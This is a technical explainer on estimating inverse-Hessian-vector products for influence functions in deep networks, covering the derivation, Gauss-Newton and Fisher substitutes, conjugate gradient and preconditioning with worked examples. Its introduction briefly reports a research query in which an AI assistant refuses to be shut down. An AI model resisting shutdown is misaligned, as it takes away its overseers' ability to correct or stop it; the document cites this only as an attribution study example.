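# Estimating inverse-Hessian-vector products for influence functions in deep networks

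## What is an inverse-Hessian-vector product, and why does an influence score need one?

Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output of a trained model, such as the label a classifier gives to a photograph or the probability a language model assigns to a sentence. Each training example gets a number, called its influence score, and sorting by score shows which examples moved the output most. Frank Hampel introduced the technique in robust statistics in 1974. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to deep learning and used it to find mislabelled emails in a spam dataset. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a dialogue in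 which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For the largest model, the most influential text they found was a science fiction passage in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

In principle, we can measure a training example's contribution directly by deleting it, retraining the model without it, and seeing how much the output changes. This is called leave-one-out retraining. It requires a full training run per example, so a dataset of a million documents would need a million runs. An influence score estimates the same change using only derivatives at the existing model's final weights. The estimate contains the inverse of an enormous matrix, and most of the difficulty of computing an influence score is finding a way to avoid computing that inverse directly.

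### Deriving the score

A network's parameters, its adjustable weights, form a long vector θ. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

where L(zᵢ, θ) is the penalty for a poor prediction on training example zᵢ and n is the number of examples. Call the minimiser θ\*. An example is either in the training set or out of it, which leaves nothing to differentiate, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out. The derivation therefore gives the example z an adjustable extra weight ε and follows the minimiser as ε changes:

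θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At a minimum the gradient, the vector of derivatives with respect to every parameter, is zero. So for each small ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate this whole condition with respect to ε. The first term gives the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, times the rate at which the parameters move. The second gives the gradient on z, plus a piece that still carries a factor ε and vanishes at ε = 0. What remains is

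H · dθ/dε + g = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g,

where g = ∇L(z, θ\*) is the training gradient. The last step is the chain rule. If f is the output under study and q its gradient at θ\* (the query gradient), then f changes at the rate

df/dε = −qᵀH⁻¹g.

Each example has weight 1/n in the average loss, so removing one means setting ε = −1/n. The predicted change in f is then (1/n) qᵀH⁻¹g, where qᵀH⁻¹g is the influence score. Both H⁻¹g and H⁻¹q are inverse-Hessian-vector products (IHVPs).

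Sign conventions differ. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving an example more weight, so their formula has a minus sign, while Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, report the effect of giving it less weight, which cancels the minus sign. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that when f is the loss on a test example and the formula keeps the minus sign, a positive value marks a harmful training example and a negative value a helpful one.

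A small example shows how the approximation works. Suppose ten numbers have mean 5, one of them is 14, and the "model" is a single parameter θ fitted with the loss ½(θ − x)². The minimiser is the mean, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient on the number 14 is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula predicts that removing 14 shifts the mean by −9/10, to 4.1, but the true mean of the other nine numbers is 4.0. The error arises because the formula extrapolates linearly from the slope at ε = 0, while the minimiser changes nonlinearly with ε. For the mean, the predicted shift is too small by the factor (n − 1)/n, which hardly matters once n is in the thousands.

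### What the inverse does to a gradient

The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions in parameter space along which multiplying by H only stretches or shrinks a vector. The stretching factor, the eigenvalue, is the curvature of the loss in that direction: how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move along it. With eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues σᵢ, the score separates into a sum with one term per direction:

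qᵀH⁻¹g = Σ (uᵢ·q)(uᵢ·g) / σᵢ.

The inverse Hessian divides each component of a gradient by the curvature along it. Koh and Liang interpret H as the "resistance" of the other training examples. A small move along a high-curvature direction sharply raises the loss on those examples, so a single example can shift the parameters only slightly that way. It can shift them much further where the curvature is low, because the other examples hardly constrain the parameters there.

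A three-parameter example shows how much this matters. Suppose the Hessian is diagonal with entries 100, 1 and 0.01, so its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. Let the query gradient be q = (1, 1, 1), and let three training examples have gradients A = (10, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 0.1). The example ignores signs. The IHVP for the query is (1/100, 1/1, 1/0.01) = (0.01, 1, 100), and its dot product with each training gradient gives the exact score. The table also shows the gradient dot product, qᵀg, which is the score obtained by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix.

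| Training example | Training gradient | Curvature along it | Gradient dot product | Exact influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 0) | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |

The two rankings are opposite. C's gradient is a hundred times smaller than A's, but the curvature along it is ten thousand times smaller, so dividing by the curvature gives C the larger score. The example makes the contrast sharp by placing each gradient along a single axis. A real training gradient has some component along nearly every eigenvector, so its score is a sum of many such terms.

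Leaving out H⁻¹ also distorts influence scores on real data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and scored the training images for one test image of a 7. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either, and the training image's label alone determines the sign of the score. With H⁻¹, many of the 7s were scored as harmful.

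Because of the division, an error in a small eigenvalue changes the score much more than an equal error in a large one. If a method estimates the smallest eigenvalue in the example as 0.02 instead of 0.01, C's score falls from 10 to 5. The same error of 0.01 in the largest eigenvalue moves A's score from 0.1 to 0.09999. Accuracy therefore matters most in the flattest directions, where many solvers converge last. A matrix whose eigenvalues span such a wide range is ill-conditioned, and *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) identifies inverting a large, ill-conditioned Hessian as the main obstacle to using influence functions in deep learning.

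### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, with upward curvature in every direction and a single lowest point. This guarantees that H has an inverse and that θ(ε) is unique. It also assumes that training has reached the lowest point, because the first step of the derivation sets the gradient to zero. Deep networks generally satisfy neither assumption, though logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies both.

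Convexity fails partly because large networks often have more parameters than the data can determine. Many settings of the weights then fit the training set equally well, and moving between them leaves the loss unchanged. The curvature along such a direction is zero, and inverting the Hessian would require dividing by that zero. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) argues for dropping the Hessian altogether because the conditions that define an influence function do not hold when the Hessian has no inverse.

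The second assumption fails because practitioners usually stop training early, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the Hessian may even have negative eigenvalues. The leftover gradient is a less serious problem. Koh and Liang consider a single Newton step, the jump to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation, taken from weights that have not fully converged. The step is the sum of the usual influence and a term that depends on the leftover gradient. That term is the same whichever example one reweights, so it does not change the ranking of training examples, at least when the weights are close to a local minimum.

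The standard fix for zero eigenvalues is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue before inverting. This replaces H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. A large enough λ guarantees that the inverse exists, but it also changes the quantity that the score estimates.

Researchers disagree about how much violating these assumptions reduces the accuracy of influence scores in practice. Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional network, a type of image classifier, that had not converged after 500,000 training steps and whose Hessian was not positive definite. With λ = 0.01, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured by leave-one-out retraining. That is a strong result for a model that violates both assumptions. However, the network had only 2,616 parameters, the comparison covered only the 100 highest-scoring examples, and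 each retraining run started from the already trained weights. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that scores agreed well with retraining for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain fully connected networks.

The formula can also be justified without assuming convexity. Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through every update of a training run to find how the final weights depend on one example. They prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the result after long enough training. This makes it less surprising that the formula is useful on networks that its textbook derivation excludes, but it doesn't guarantee that the formula will work on any particular network.

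### A matrix too large to store

Even where H has an inverse, computing it is infeasible for a network of useful size. For p parameters, the matrix has p² entries. Zhu and Cangelosi estimate that forming it takes on the order of np² operations and inverting it takes on the order of p³. Koh and Liang's small network had a Hessian of about 6.8 million entries, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory. For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹² entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. A well-equipped laboratory could perhaps do that once. For a model with a billion parameters, still modest for a language model, the Hessian would take up four million terabytes and inverting it would take around 10²⁷ operations.

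The way out begins with the observation that the score never uses the matrix on its own, only its effect on a vector. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute the Hessian-vector product Hv, for any vector v, without forming H. If the parameters move a small distance r along v, the gradient changes by approximately rHv:

Hv ≈ [∇J(θ + rv) − ∇J(θ)] / r.

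The difference between two gradients, divided by a tiny number r, gives a usable estimate of Hv. It suffers from rounding error because the gradients are nearly identical and r is so small. Pearlmutter avoided this problem by taking the limit as r goes to zero, which makes Hv the derivative of the gradient along v. Applying the ordinary rules of calculus line by line to the program that computes the gradient yields a second program that computes Hv exactly. Its time and memory use grow in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square.

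Modern software computes Hessian-vector products automatically. One method computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the resulting number. For the function a²b, the gradient is (2ab, a²). With v = (1, 0), the dot product is 2ab, whose gradient is (2b, 2a). At a = 1, b = 2, this equals (4, 2). The full Hessian at that point has rows (4, 2) and (2, 0), so the method gives the correct product without computing the bottom-right entry. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes a more efficient variant, which first computes the slope of the loss along v in a forward pass and then differentiates that slope backwards through the network.

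A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to the machine learning conference ICLR, timed Hessian-vector products on an image classifier and two transformers. In the software library JAX, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, whose tools for computing these products were then immature, it took four to five times as long for the transformers. These timings are for one batch of data, and a random batch gives only a noisy estimate of the product with H. Because H is an average over the whole training set, an exact product needs a pass through all n examples.

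This technique multiplies a vector by H, but the score requires multiplying by H⁻¹. Since x = H⁻¹q is the solution of the linear equation Hx = q, a solver can propose an x, compute Hx, compare the result with q and correct x. Each step requires only another Hessian-vector product. Pearlmutter had already suggested using the technique this way, but Grosse and colleagues say that one common solver often needs thousands of steps per IHVP.

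### One solve per query

Each solve takes so much computation that the order of multiplication matters. Because H is symmetric, computing H⁻¹q and taking its dot product with each training example's g gives the same scores as following the derivation directly, which means computing H⁻¹g for each example and taking its dot product with q. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹q first, and later work has followed them. In one of their experiments, which uses 55,000 handwritten digits, this replaces 55,000 solves per query with one. Grosse and colleagues consider this option one of the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

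In the running example, the single solve gives (0.01, 1, 100). After that, scoring A, B, C or any further example takes one dot product. The vector also shows in advance that training gradients with some component along the third axis will score highly for this query.

This saves computation when there are few queries and many training examples, which is the usual situation. When there is a single suspect document and thousands of outputs it might have affected, it is better to compute one inverse-Hessian-vector product for the document and reuse it for every output.

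After the solve, the dot products take little compute, but each needs a training gradient. Finding the most influential examples in a whole dataset therefore requires computing the gradient of every example, and a better solver doesn't reduce this work. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that this backward pass over the full training set can be a substantial part of the total compute.

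### Checking scores against retraining

Leave-one-out retraining is the obvious standard for judging an influence score, but it is unreliable for deep networks. The initial weights and batch order are random, so two training runs on identical data produce different models. Deleting one example out of many thousands may change an output by less than the difference between two such runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how the whole distribution shifts when an example is removed. A less demanding remedy is to average over several runs, but this multiplies the compute needed for retraining, which was already too high.

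Much recent work relies instead on the linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) in *TRAK*. The procedure draws many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, trains a model on each and records the output under study. It then predicts each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 when the orders agree, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Park and colleagues found that between 100 and 500 retrained models give a stable estimate.

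The running example has three possible subsets of two. Adding the exact scores predicts 1.1 for A and B together, 10.1 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. Adding the gradient dot products predicts 11, 10.1 and 1.1, in the same order. If the three retrained models matched the predictions from the exact scores, the exact scores would have an LDS of 1 and the gradient dot products an LDS of −1.

The LDS depends only on rank order, so halving every score would not change it. It also relies on the assumption that the effects of examples add up, so it can be misleading when two examples are near-duplicates and either would have the same effect alone as both together. Influence functions rely on the same assumption, since a first-order formula adds effects. On real networks, the LDS is far from perfect. Wang and colleagues, using a carefully computed IHVP, report an LDS of around 0.5 across many settings,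 often rising to 0.6 when they average the scores from several separately trained models.

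## Why is the Hessian replaced by the Gauss-Newton matrix?

A deep network's Hessian can have zero and negative eigenvalues, so most attribution methods instead invert the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which keeps only the part of the Hessian that cannot have negative eigenvalues.

### What zero and negative eigenvalues do to a score

In the running example, the curvatures are 100, 1 and 0.01, and the query gradient is (1, 1, 1). If the third curvature were zero instead, the third equation in Hx = q would become 0·x₃ = 1, which has no solution. If the query gradient also had no component along that axis, the equation would be 0·x₃ = 0. Any x₃ would then solve it, and training example C could receive any score. Damping gives the equation a single solution, which is x₃ = 1/λ for the original query gradient. C's score is then 0.1/λ, which depends on the damping constant but not on the curvature.

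Now suppose the third curvature is −0.01. The inverse exists, and C's score is −10 instead of 10, but the score no longer describes the effect of retraining. Along this axis, the parameters are at a local maximum of the loss instead of a minimum. Martens and Sutskever point out in *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization* that a quadratic approximation with negative curvature has no minimum, because its value keeps falling as the steps get larger. The formula −H⁻¹g still returns a vector, but it predicts that giving C more weight in training would raise the loss on C itself.

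Damping can make this worse, because λ may almost cancel the negative eigenvalue and leave a denominator close to zero. The table compares a value of −0.01 for the third curvature with the original 0.01.

| λ | 1/(−0.01 + λ) | C's score | 1/(0.01 + λ) | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | −1000 | −100 | 52.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.011 | 1000 | 100 | 47.6 | 4.76 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 1.11 | 9.1 | 0.91 |

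Raising λ by 0.002 moves C from the bottom of the ranking to the top when the curvature is negative, but lowers its score by about a tenth when the curvature is positive. A λ of 0.1 safely exceeds the magnitude of the negative eigenvalue here, but choosing a safe value requires knowing the most negative eigenvalue of the whole Hessian, which differs between networks and changes during training.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) ran into this instability when tracing the outputs of vision-language models to their training examples, using a subset of about 600 million parameters. It first tried the raw Hessian with conjugate gradient, a solver that requires positive eigenvalues. The solver repeatedly hit negative curvature and stopped early. As the step limit increased from 10 to 40 and then 160, the largest absolute score rose from 0.19 to 0.35 and then 3.31. None of the ten top-ranked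 training examples at 10 steps were in the top ten at 160 steps.

### Splitting the Hessian in two

The Gauss-Newton matrix comes from applying the chain rule twice. Let y be the vector of outputs that the network computes for one training example. For a classifier, these are the logits, the raw scores for each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Let ℓ(y) be the loss as a function of those outputs, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter. The gradient of the loss on this example is

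g = Jᵀ∇ℓ.

Both factors change with the parameters, so differentiating again gives two terms:

∇²L = JᵀH_yJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂yₖ) ∇²yₖ.

Here H_y is the output curvature, the small matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first term describes how the loss curves as the outputs move. The second contains the network's own second derivatives, ∇²yₖ, each multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Averaging both terms over the training set gives

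H = G + R,

where G is the average of JᵀH_yJ and R is the average of everything else.

G has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs. The loss need not be convex in the parameters, which for a deep network it almost never is. For any direction v in parameter space,

vᵀGv = (1/n) Σᵢ (Jᵢv)ᵀ H_y,ᵢ (Jᵢv).

The vector Jᵢv is the rate at which the outputs on example i change as the parameters move along v. The loss is convex in the outputs, so H_y has no negative eigenvalues, and no term (Jᵢv)ᵀH_y(Jᵢv) in the sum can be negative. If v is an eigenvector of G with length 1, then vᵀGv is its eigenvalue, so G has no negative eigenvalues.

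The usual losses meet the condition. For squared error, ½‖y − t‖² with target t, H_y is the identity. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, aᵀH_ya equals the variance of the entries of a under the model's predicted probabilities, and a variance is never negative.

G still has zero eigenvalues, because each example adds at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the network has outputs. With 50,000 images and ten classes, G has at most 500,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so in a network with ten million parameters at least 9.5 million are zero. G therefore still needs damping, but any positive λ now guarantees an inverse, and no denominator can be smaller than λ.

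In the running example, suppose the third curvature, −0.01, is the sum of 0.01 from G and −0.02 from R. Dropping R restores the original curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, and C's score again changes smoothly with λ.

The Gauss-Newton matrix G also suits solvers that need only matrix-vector products. To compute Gv without forming G, a program finds Jv in a forward pass, multiplies the result by the small matrix H_y, and then multiplies by Jᵀ with ordinary backpropagation. According to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014), estimates of G from a random batch also tend to be steadier than estimates of the Hessian, because positive and negative contributions from different examples cannot cancel.

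G can still be very hard to invert, because removing the negative eigenvalues does not narrow the wide range of the positive ones. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, the solver also failed to reliably reduce its error with the Gauss-Newton matrix, even under heavy damping.

### When the discarded part is small

R vanishes when the slope ∂ℓ/∂yₖ is zero for every output on every training example. A minimum of the average loss is not enough, because the gradients on individual examples can be nonzero there and cancel each other. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove a bound on the difference between H and G that shrinks as these slopes shrink. An image classifier that fits all its labels may come close to this condition, but a language model generally cannot, because the same opening words have many possible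 continuations and the model cannot give each of them a probability near 1.

Even when a classifier fits well and R is small, R may not be small relative to G. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct label probability p. The slope of the loss has size 1 − p, and the output curvature is p(1 − p). As p approaches 1, both shrink in proportion to 1 − p, so G can shrink as quickly as R. The bound limits the absolute difference between the matrices, but the inverse is sensitive to relative errors in small eigenvalues.

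R is also small when the network's own second derivatives are small, as they are in very wide networks. With suitable initial weights and a small learning rate, the outputs of such a network stay close to a linear function of its parameters throughout training, which is called the neural tangent kernel regime. When Bae and colleagues widened a multilayer perceptron trained on handwritten digits, the error from treating the network as linear fell.

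A ReLU passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative inputs into zero, so it has no curvature except at the kink. Martens concluded that H and G coincide for ReLU networks wherever H exists. Hong gives a two-layer counterexample, y = w₂·ReLU(w₁x). With either weight fixed, y is linear in the other away from the kink, but the two weights multiply each other, so the mixed second derivative of y is not zero.

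As a numerical example, suppose the input and both weights are 1, so the output y is 1 and the Jacobian is (1, 1), and let the loss be ½(y − t)². Every entry of G is 1, whatever the target t is. R has zeros on its diagonal and y − t in its other two entries. Both matrices have eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) for all three targets below.

| Target t | Curvature of H along (1, 1) | Curvature of H along (1, −1) | Curvature of G along the same two directions |
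|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 and 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 and 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 and 0 |

H and G are equal only when the output equals the target, but their diagonals are always equal. In larger ReLU networks, R is likewise zero within each layer and can be non-zero between layers. Using G instead of H in a ReLU network therefore adds no further error to a method that already ignores interactions between layers, as Kronecker-factored methods do.

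### Gauss-Newton, Fisher and empirical Fisher

Attribution papers often refer to G as the Fisher information matrix. The two have different definitions but are equal for the usual losses. The Fisher matrix F is the average of g̃g̃ᵀ over training inputs and random labels, where g̃ is the gradient of the loss for a label drawn from the model's predicted probabilities for that input. The empirical Fisher is the average of ggᵀ over the training data, where g is the gradient for the input's training label. The names can be confusing because many statisticians call F itself the empirical Fisher, as Kunstner and colleagues note.

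A classifier with two classes and a single logit shows how the matrices are related. Let p be the predicted probability of label 1. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p − 1 if the label is 1, and p if it is 0. Drawing the label from the model gives an average squared slope of

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is exactly the output curvature in G. So F = G. Martens proves the same equality for a broad class of models that includes squared error and softmax cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, it holds when the outputs are the logits, with the softmax counted as part of the loss.

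The empirical Fisher uses the observed labels, which changes the weight of each example. If p is 0.9, an example's weight is 0.09 in F, but in the empirical Fisher it is 0.01 if the label is 1 and 0.81 if the label is 0. If nine in ten such examples have label 1, the average weight in the empirical Fisher is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and the two matrices agree. But if the network has memorised its training labels and gives each one a probability of 0.99, the weight is 0.0099 in F and 0.0001 in the empirical Fisher. The few examples that the network still gets wrong then dominate the empirical Fisher.

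Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher generally matches the Fisher matrix F only when the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. Large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly do not meet the second condition, and for them the empirical Fisher approaches zero while the Hessian generally does not. The empirical Fisher is also no faster to compute, because drawing one label per input from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that optimisers based on the empirical Fisher work well in practice, and suggest that they do so by adapting to noise in the gradients. That would explain faster training, but it is no reason to expect accurate influence scores.

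### Which matrix attribution methods use

The damped Gauss-Newton matrix, G + λI, is a common choice. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend it for networks that have not fully converged, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses it to score groups of training examples. Wang and colleagues assume G ≈ H throughout and use the term "inverse-Hessian-vector product" for both H⁻¹v and G⁻¹v, so readers can't tell from the term alone which matrix a paper inverted. The empirical Fisher is also used, and *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists it alongside G as a substitute for the Hessian.

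Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, argue for observed labels. Grosse and colleagues drew labels from the model, but Yu and colleagues use the empirical Fisher for every curvature estimate. They reason that the matrix in an influence score comes from differentiating the condition that the training loss has zero gradient, so it should be based on that loss, which is cross-entropy. Their October 2026 benchmark fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, then tests whether attribution methods can find the documents from which the model learned each fact.

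This is a good reason to keep cross-entropy for the curvature when the gradients in the score come from another loss, as they do in part of the benchmark, but it is a weaker reason to use observed labels. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition gives H = G + R, and the empirical Fisher is close to G only under the demanding conditions above. Those conditions look doubtful here, since some of the models were trained for 200 passes over their documents. Yu and colleagues also show that the cross-entropy gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's predicted probability. A product of two such gradients contains (1 − p)², so confidently predicted tokens contribute almost nothing to the empirical Fisher.

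The resulting scores were still useful. On one of the benchmark's tasks, EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation used here with observed labels, recovered 70% of the relevant documents when each fact came from one document and 45% when each came from fifty. Most other gradient-based methods did worse on that task. The comparison doesn't show how much the choice of labels mattered, because the methods differ in many other ways.

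The number of examples used to estimate the matrix also matters. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* built an empirical Fisher from 32 examples, so at most 32 of its roughly 600 million eigenvalues were non-zero. Along every other direction, the damped inverse divides by the damping constant λ. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.987 with the original query gradient, so the scores were close to a rescaled gradient dot product. Standard checks did not reveal this, because the solver was accurate and rankings based on separate sets of examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.993. The rankings agreed largely because they all used the same damping constant, which dominated the result.

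### The case against the substitution

R describes real curvature, so dropping it can introduce an error even where the Hessian is already positive definite. In the two-weight network with target 2, H is the identity matrix, but G has an eigenvalue of zero along (1, −1). With λ = 0.01, the damped inverse of H multiplies a gradient component in that direction by 0.99, whereas the damped inverse of G multiplies it by 100, as if the loss barely constrained that direction.

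The usual arguments for G come from optimisation, where it has worked well. Martens suggests that curvature from the network itself is less trustworthy over long distances because its sign can change often as the parameters move, whereas the curvature in G is never negative. An optimiser takes sizeable steps, so it benefits from a matrix that stays reliable away from the current weights. But an influence score is a derivative at a single point, where R is as much a part of the curvature as G. Hong likewise cautions that the preference for G in optimisation does not make R irrelevant to influence functions.

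A better defence is that G is exact for a different problem, in which the network is replaced by its linear approximation around the current weights, so that each output changes linearly with the parameters. Martens and Sutskever show that the Hessian of the loss for this linearised network, at the current weights, is G. Bae and colleagues extend the result to influence scores. Their objective uses the linearised network and a quadratic approximation of the loss, and penalises moving away from the current predictions and weights. The parameter change computed with (G + λI)⁻¹ is the exact solution to this objective and approximates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

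One advantage of G over H for a network that stopped training early is that the linearised problem has a unique solution at any weights, if λ is positive and the loss is convex in the outputs. But that solution leaves out every effect of the training example that depends on the network's own curvature. Hong found that replacing H with G reduced attribution quality most in networks that had trained only briefly.

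## How does conjugate gradient compute the product, and what limits it?

Conjugate gradient solves the equation (H + λI)x = q using only Hessian-vector products. Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published the method in 1952, and Koh and Liang used it, along with LiSSA, for influence functions. Conjugate gradient reaches the exact IHVP if every product is exact and it runs for enough iterations. Running it that long is rarely feasible for deep networks, so the influence scores depend on how close the solver is to the solution when it stops.

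### Turning the inverse into a minimisation

Consider a quadratic function of a candidate vector x:

φ(x) = ½xᵀ(H + λI)x − xᵀq.

The gradient of φ is (H + λI)x − q, which is zero exactly when x = (H + λI)⁻¹q. If every eigenvalue of H + λI is positive, φ is bowl-shaped and its only minimum is the IHVP. The network's weights stay fixed, and only x changes. The negative gradient, r = q − (H + λI)x, is the residual, the part of q that (H + λI)x does not reproduce at the current x.

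Gradient descent, the obvious way to minimise φ, is very slow when the curvatures differ widely. Each step moves x by a fixed multiple of the residual. In the running example, with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01 and λ = 0, this multiple must stay below 0.02 or the first component diverges. Each step then closes less than 0.02% of the remaining gap in the third component, so closing 90% of that gap takes more than 11,000 steps.

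Conjugate gradient instead moves along conjugate directions. Two directions d₁ and d₂ are conjugate if d₁ᵀ(H + λI)d₂ = 0. Once the solver has minimised φ along d₁, φ stays minimised along d₁ when the solver moves along d₂, so it never has to search the same direction twice.

### The algorithm

The solver starts with x = 0, so the residual r and the first direction d both equal q. It then repeats five operations:

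1. Compute w = (H + λI)d, which takes one Hessian-vector product.
2. Compute the step length α = rᵀr / dᵀw, which minimises φ along d.
3. Replace x with x + αd.
4. Compute the new residual r′ = r − αw, which needs no further Hessian-vector product.
5. Compute β = r′ᵀr′ / rᵀr, replace d with r′ + βd, and replace r with r′. This choice of β makes the new direction conjugate to all earlier ones.

Almost all the computation is in the product with H, because an exact product needs a pass over all n training examples. The solver also stores four vectors as long as the parameter vector. In exact arithmetic, it finishes in at most p steps for p parameters. That was feasible for Koh and Liang's network of 2,616 parameters, and the correlation of 0.86 with retraining came from conjugate gradient. For larger networks, even 100 steps take a long time. If a Hessian-vector product takes two to three times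 as long as a gradient, 100 steps for a single query take as long as 200 to 300 gradient passes over the training set.

The running example has three parameters, so it needs at most three steps. The residual starts with length 1.73.

| Step | x | Length of residual | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.030, 0.030, 0.030) | 2.41 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | (0.0099, 1.99, 2.01) | 1.39 | 0.099 | 1.99 | 0.20 |
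| 3 | (0.01, 1, 100) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

In step one, α is 3/101.01, or about 0.030, and x is the query gradient times α. The scores are therefore the gradient dot products times 0.030, and they rank the examples A, B, C. For any network and any query, a run that starts from zero and stops after one step ranks training examples exactly as the gradient dot product does. After step two, A's score is within 1% of its exact value, B's is twice its exact value, and C's is 2% of its exact value. The correct order, C, B, A, appears only at step three.

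Stopping early thus introduces a systematic error. It leaves the low-curvature components of the IHVP too small, much as a larger damping constant would.

### Why high-curvature directions converge first

Martens and Sutskever explain this order with polynomials. After t steps, the fraction of the original error that remains along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ is P(σ), where P is a polynomial of degree t with P(0) = 1. Of these polynomials, conjugate gradient finds the one that minimizes φ. To remove the error along a direction, P needs a root near that direction's eigenvalue. A root at 100 barely changes the error at 0.01, multiplying it by 0.9999, but a root at 0.01 multiplies the error at 100 by −9,999. The solver can therefore place a root near a small eigenvalue only after other roots have shrunk the errors at large eigenvalues enough to offset this growth.

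The number of steps depends on how the eigenvalues are spread. Conjugate gradient finishes in as many steps as there are distinct eigenvalues, and it gets close in about m steps if they form m tight clusters. Damping the Gauss-Newton matrix helps by moving its many zero eigenvalues to λ, but the non-zero eigenvalues may still span several orders of magnitude.

A general bound uses only the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022), by Fisher, Liu and colleagues, includes a full proof. If e is the difference between x and the exact solution, and the error is measured as E = eᵀ(H + λI)e, then after t steps

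E_t ≤ 4 · ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))²ᵗ · E₀.

The number of steps needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with √κ. For κ = 10,000, as in the running example, the bound guarantees an error below 1% of its starting value after 150 steps. The example needs only three steps because it has only three eigenvalues, but a network with millions of eigenvalues can come much closer to the worst case.

Damping speeds up the solve by raising the smallest eigenvalue. With λ = 1, the condition number in the example falls to 100 and the bound to 15 steps. But damping also changes the solution, and C's exact score falls from 10 to 0.1.

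### Preconditioning

Preconditioning reduces the number of steps without changing the final answer. It uses a matrix M that resembles H + λI but is easy to invert. At each step the solver computes y = M⁻¹r, then uses y instead of r to build the next direction and rᵀy instead of rᵀr in the formulas for α and β. If M equals H + λI, the first step gives the exact solution. It is hard to find an M that is close enough to H + λI to help but still easy to invert and store.

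Martens and Sutskever favour diagonal matrices, which need only one number per parameter. Computing the exact diagonal of a network's Hessian takes too much computation, so they use approximations, such as the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, which takes almost no extra computation once the gradients are available. They also recommend raising the entries to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the correction gentler. In the running example, a power of 0.75 reduces the condition number from 10,000 to 10 and the bound from 150 steps to 5. The method looks better in this example than it would in a real network because the example's Hessian is diagonal. In a real network the parameters interact, and a diagonal matrix cannot represent those interactions.

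The correction is gentle because Martens and Sutskever found directions of very low curvature untrustworthy in training. Those directions matter more for an influence score, since the exact inverse gives them the most weight, and this is a reason to use a more accurate preconditioner. Wang and colleagues use EK-FAC as the preconditioner, though their solver is closer to LiSSA than to conjugate gradient.

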